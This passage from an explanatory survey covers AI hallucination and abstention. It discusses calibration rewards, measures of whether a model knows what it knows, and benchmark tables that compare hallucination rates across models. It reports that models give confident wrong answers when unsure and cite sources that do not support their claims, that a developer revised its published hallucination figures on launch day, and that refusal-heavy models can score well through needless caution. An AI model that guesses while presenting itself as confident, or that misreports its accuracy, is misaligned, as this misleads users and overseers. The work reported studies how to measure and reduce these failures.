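| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Unknown claims removed or replaced with refusals | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Judging by the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. The model now refused to write about half of the people, and according to Becker and colleagues, the other model had hallucinated about almost all of these. On a second test, covering 500 varied topics, the model sometimes refused to write about well-known ones.

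The rewritten data had refusals added and contained fewer unknown facts, so either change could have made the model more cautious. An older method only deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. It raised the share of supported claims to 45.1%, with three refusals. Removing doubtful claims therefore seems to help even when the model does not learn to refuse.

### Rewarding honest confidence

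Developers can also reward a model directly for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, give an answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

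The reward for being right is necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The scoring rule matters too. With a logarithmic rule in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward by giving that one.

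Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that come with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, one or both of the relevant paragraphs were missing. They compared their reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and also tested the models on six datasets not used in training:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | Calibration error, new datasets |
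| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The finding that base models are well calibrated is about their probabilities, while this table reports the confidence they state in words, so the base model's high calibration error doesn't contradict it. After ordinary training, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward improved this considerably but lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of the gain carried over to new datasets, but calibration was worse there, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

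The new reward does not make a model abstain. A developer still has to choose a confidence threshold, and an AUROC of 0.69 means that the model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. At that AUROC, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a model with 62% accuracy would have to abstain on about 97% of questions for 90% of its answers to be right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports a larger loss of accuracy in one version of its method. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics, it had the best calibration on both mathematics and other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In tests on mathematical problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that existing methods which train accuracy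 and calibration together can't fix overconfidence without noticeably reducing performance. However, the main method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* lost only 0.2 points on mathematics, so the conflict between accuracy and calibration doesn't seem unavoidable, at least in a model of that size.

A model could also report its confidence before it starts reasoning, which would let a system skip questions that aren't worth the computation. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to estimate their confidence both before and after reasoning. It gave the best trade-off of the methods compared on a 7-billion-parameter model and was among the best calibrated on a 30-billion-parameter model.

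### Knowing one's limits and acting on them

Better incentives may not solve the problem, because a penalty for errors can make a model more cautious without helping it identify which of its answers are wrong. If its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, abstaining more often will remove both at the same rate.

One result from Kalai and colleagues suggests that some models already have information about which questions they are likely to get wrong, and need only an incentive to use it. On SimpleQA with ordinary prompts, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt told it to guess if unsure, it answered almost everything, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About 43% of its answers with ordinary prompts were right, but only about 9% of the extra answers were, so it had abstained on questions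 it was more likely to get wrong. The older o4-mini, which answers nearly everything, had higher accuracy with ordinary prompts, but GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead when both models were told to guess.

Damani and colleagues' results partly support the same conclusion. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but the probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. The answer probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not. On the training task, the calibration reward raised the AUROC of stated confidence only to 0.69, so it may have done little more than bring that existing information into the stated confidence. On new datasets, though, the reward improved discrimination, with stated confidence reaching 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's answer probabilities.

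Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, designed their experiment to separate discrimination from caution. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned 0, and a "no" earned 1 point whether or not the answer was right. A model that said "no" therefore gained nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Because the reward depended on two separate conversations, they replaced ordinary gradient-based training with a method that scored many slightly altered copies of the model and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better copies.

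They measured discrimination with

d′ = z(share of "yes" when the answer is right) − z(share of "yes" when the answer is wrong)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a model can't raise d′ just by saying "yes" more or less often. For Qwen2.5 3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The reported figures imply that the model originally said "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these shares were 71% and 31%. If the model had only become less cautious, saying "yes" to 31% of the questions it got wrong would have meant saying "yes" to about 42% of those it got right.

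Training can therefore improve a model's judgement of what it knows, as well as its willingness to act on that judgement. The improvement also extended to other datasets and languages, and to invented facts the researchers had taught the model beforehand. The model had never practised judging whether it knew those facts, so it can't simply have memorised which questions it tends to get wrong. It probably learned to use information already in its parameters, which would fit the earlier evidence from probes. This kind of training is unlikely to expose a false belief the model holds as firmly as a true one.

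Large commercial models also had room to improve. GPT 5.2 had a d′ of 0.94 and got 85% of the trivia questions right, but it responded "yes" for about 77% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for about 53% of the questions it missed, and Gemini 3 Flash for about 88%.

How often a model has to abstain also depends on its accuracy. After training, Qwen2.5 3B was slightly better than GPT 5.2 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but it got only 51% of the questions right. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, if 90% of the answers given had to be right, Qwen2.5 3B could answer only about 7% of the questions, compared with about 81% for GPT 5.2.

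## How often do current systems answer when they should abstain?

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since had several successors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, asks most major models the same hard factual questions soon after they come out. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a model does best by answering only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

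In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It got 79% right, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.2's rate is therefore about 57%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%.

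### Three denominators

The difference comes from the denominator. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. Other tests divide by all questions or by the questions the model attempted.

On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version, attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it partly answered or declined. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 672 right. Of the other 328, it would get about 238 wrong, partly answer about 24 and decline 66.

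The table compares these results with OpenAI's 2025 figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, where the model answered 48% of the questions and got 26% wrong:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 23.8% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 25.5% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 72.6% | 33% |

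The two models look about equal on the first measure, but Fable 5.1 looks much better on the second and much worse on the third. The questions differ, so the table doesn't show which model is better. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second measure. The third is how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, so it comes closest to measuring whether the model abstains when it should.

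But the third measure can get worse when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it later gets 20 of the declined questions right, its rate doubles to 10/20, although it makes no new errors. A model that gets few questions right can also have a very low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at one point had the lowest rate on the original questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%.

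Developers' own figures can differ even more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed on launch day. Archived copies show the model's hallucination rate going from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. The choice of questions and the denominator may each explain part of the gap, so neither set of figures can be converted into the other. Both show a large improvement from Sol to Astra.

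### Rates that rise and fall

These are some of the rates on AA-Omniscience since it began, all with questions not answered correctly as the denominator:

| Model | Date of result | Questions | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Original | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | Original | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | First half of 2026 | Original | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Original | 92% |
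| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | Original | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Original | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Original | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | Version 1.1 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | Version 1.1 | 4% |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The figure for Fable 5.2 is derived from its accuracy and net score, which are rounded, so that model's true rate could be several points higher or lower.

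Newer models do not always have lower rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's rate climbed to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.8 percentage points and the share answered wrongly rose by about as much, so the net score stayed the same. We would expect roughly this result if Anthropic had only lowered the model's threshold for answering.

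GPT-6 Astra improved differently, because its accuracy rose by four points while its hallucination rate fell. Declining more questions can't raise accuracy, so Astra must have learned more facts, become better at recalling them, or both. It may also have become better at recognising which questions to decline, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a low hallucination rate but not the highest net score. Three configurations of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the rest. If it answered half of all questions correctly, for example, it would have been wrong on only 2% of them. It would then beat Fable 5.2 under any scoring rule that deducts more than about three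 points for a wrong answer.

Developers now have some incentive to lower these rates. Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On that part of the ranking, a model that gets fewer than half of the questions right would score better by declining them all than by answering them all. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for declining. Models do about equally well on the published questions and the secret ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models in October 2026, so memorising the published ones probably doesn't explain much of the progress.

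### Unanswerable and underspecified questions

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, but AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, also tests questions that don't. Its 20 datasets include subjective questions and questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. The question about the dog's prednisone is one with missing details.

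Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most directly. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

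One plausible cause is that reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses solvable problems, so a model never gets a reward for pointing out that a problem has no solution.

Newer results suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models worse at abstaining. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 350 short questions about extremely obscure or invented facts, artworks and research papers. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often. But these questions don't test whether a model notices that the user left something out, so they don't overturn the AbstentionBench result for underspecified questions.

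### Invented entities, recent events, obscure facts and withheld values

A test published in September 2026 covers four more specific reasons for abstaining. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 750 questions of each type:

- Questions about people, places, organisations, concepts and works that they had invented.
- Questions about events after the models' training data ended.
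- Questions about real but obscure facts.
- Questions about a short document in which the word "redacted" replaced the value they asked for.

They ran the test on 14 models between 2 and 5 August 2026, with search and reasoning switched off. A program sorted each response into declined, hedged, right without qualification or wrong without qualification. Some of the results were:

| Model | Declined or hedged | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of unhedged answers |
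| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% | 80% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 88% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o were both wrong in 80% of their unhedged answers, but GPT-4o gave more than four times as many wrong answers because it gave many more unhedged answers overall. Both percentages are high because half of the test asked about invented entities or withheld values, where any unhedged answer was wrong.

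The models did best on withheld values. For 259 of the documents, Şenol and colleagues also asked the question with the missing value restored. The models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there, so they weren't refusing everything. However, the word "redacted" marks where the value is missing, while nothing in the question about the dog shows that its weight is missing.

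Şenol and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 by combining its restraint, its avoidance of unqualified errors and the accuracy of its stated confidence. Obscure facts were the hardest, with an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for withheld values. Scores on invented entities varied most, from 0.11 to 0.93. Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, but not necessarily on withheld values. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on withheld values, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on withheld values. This pattern is uncertain with only 14 models, but a high score on invented entities is a poor reason for a company to choose a chatbot to answer from its own documents.

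The percentages in the table overstate the errors. Compared with two people who labelled a sample of 560 responses, the program missed many refusals and hedges, and it overstated the rate of unqualified wrong answers by about 15 percentage points on average. It undercounted refusals and hedges less for Claude models than for the others, which exaggerates Claude's lead, but the human labels still put the same four Claude models in the first four places. The test also has no matched questions about real people, earlier events or common facts, so models could score well partly through needless caution.

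Şenol and colleagues compared four newer models with older ones from the same families. Each newer model had a higher combined score, by 0.05 on average, but a higher score doesn't always mean fewer falsehoods. Claude 5 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 4 Sonnet because it gave more right answers and its confidence matched its accuracy better, yet its share of unqualified wrong answers rose from 13% to 16%.

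### Long answers with citations

Most of these tests use questions with short answers. People often ask chatbots for longer ones, which contain many claims, and the choice to answer or abstain would apply to each claim separately. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, published in February 2026, to measure errors in such answers. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

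Outside programming, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each response and checks the source of each, reading the full text if necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole response counts if it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Average rates, to the nearest per cent, included:

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
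| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 79 | 73 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

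Even the best configuration, Opus 4.5 with search, had a rate of about 30%. That rate includes true claims with a source that doesn't support them or a wrong page reference, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. In a check of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

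Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have rates as low as about 1% without search on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5 had a rate of 92.8%.

Errors can also spread within a conversation. In the three subjects that required citations, rates rose in later turns, and 3 to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response reappeared later. Earlier errors become part of the prompt, and the model may treat them as facts. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower than the opening ones.

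### Larger models and longer reasoning

Within each model family on HalluHard, larger models had lower average hallucination rates, while on AbstentionBench size made little difference. The two tests measure different things. A larger model retains more facts, so it lacks the answer less often and makes fewer errors, even if it is no better at detecting when it does lack the answer. Extra facts help much less on questions that have no answer.

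The knowledge that a larger model gains may also be incomplete, because the model will recognise more names but know little else about some of them. Fan and colleagues found that models gave false answers more often about obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones, and abstained more often on the invented ones. They suggest that obscure titles appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented titles don't appear at all. This fits the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the tendency to decline.

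Reasoning helped some models but not others. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Models that reasoned more also wrote more detailed answers. GPT-5.2's sampled claims contained 647 different references without reasoning and 920 with high effort, and each additional reference is another opportunity for error.

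### Search and the judgement it leaves

With search, a model can find facts on the web that were missing from its training data, and its parameters don't have to store them. This is nearly enough to answer short questions correctly. GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% right on SimpleQA, where an estimated 3% or so of the reference answers are themselves wrong.

With long answers, the model still has to judge whether a page supports what it is about to write. Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure on research questions:

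| Model | Wrong reference | Reference doesn't support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models mostly cited works that exist, but GPT-5.2 still cited about half of them for claims they don't support. These errors are harder for a user to catch than an invented title because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

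This is partly a limitation of the tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have seen only an abstract or a snippet. A model could still have made a more general claim or said that it had not read the paper. Better tools would make this situation less common, but they wouldn't train models to respond well when it occurs. Search also didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, as did Opus 4.5's in programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

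### Is there a floor?

The clearest sign of progress is the best net score on *AA-Omniscience*. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the first half of 2026, the top score was 33. Claude Fable 5 raised it to 40 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on version 1.1, on which most models score lower than on the original, so the jump isn't due to easier questions.

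Most of that progress seems to come from models knowing more, but no model can know everything. Fan and colleagues argue that obscure facts will remain difficult because new ones keep appearing. This is a good reason to expect a limit on how many questions a model can answer from memory, but a model can still avoid wrong answers by declining the other questions.

The evidence for a minimum rate of wrong answers is weaker. The poor results on underspecified questions support one, as do models such as Claude 5 Sonnet that give more right answers than their predecessors but also more wrong ones. HalluHard's 30% would be stronger evidence if it had held across several generations of models, but it was measured only once, on models from late 2025, and models have improved a lot on AA-Omniscience since then.

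Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% shows that a large model can avoid most wrong answers on hard questions if it declines often enough. A model's guessing rate can also change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right, and its successor did so for 51%. Because the rate changed this much between releases, it probably depends more on how developers train their models than on a fixed limit.
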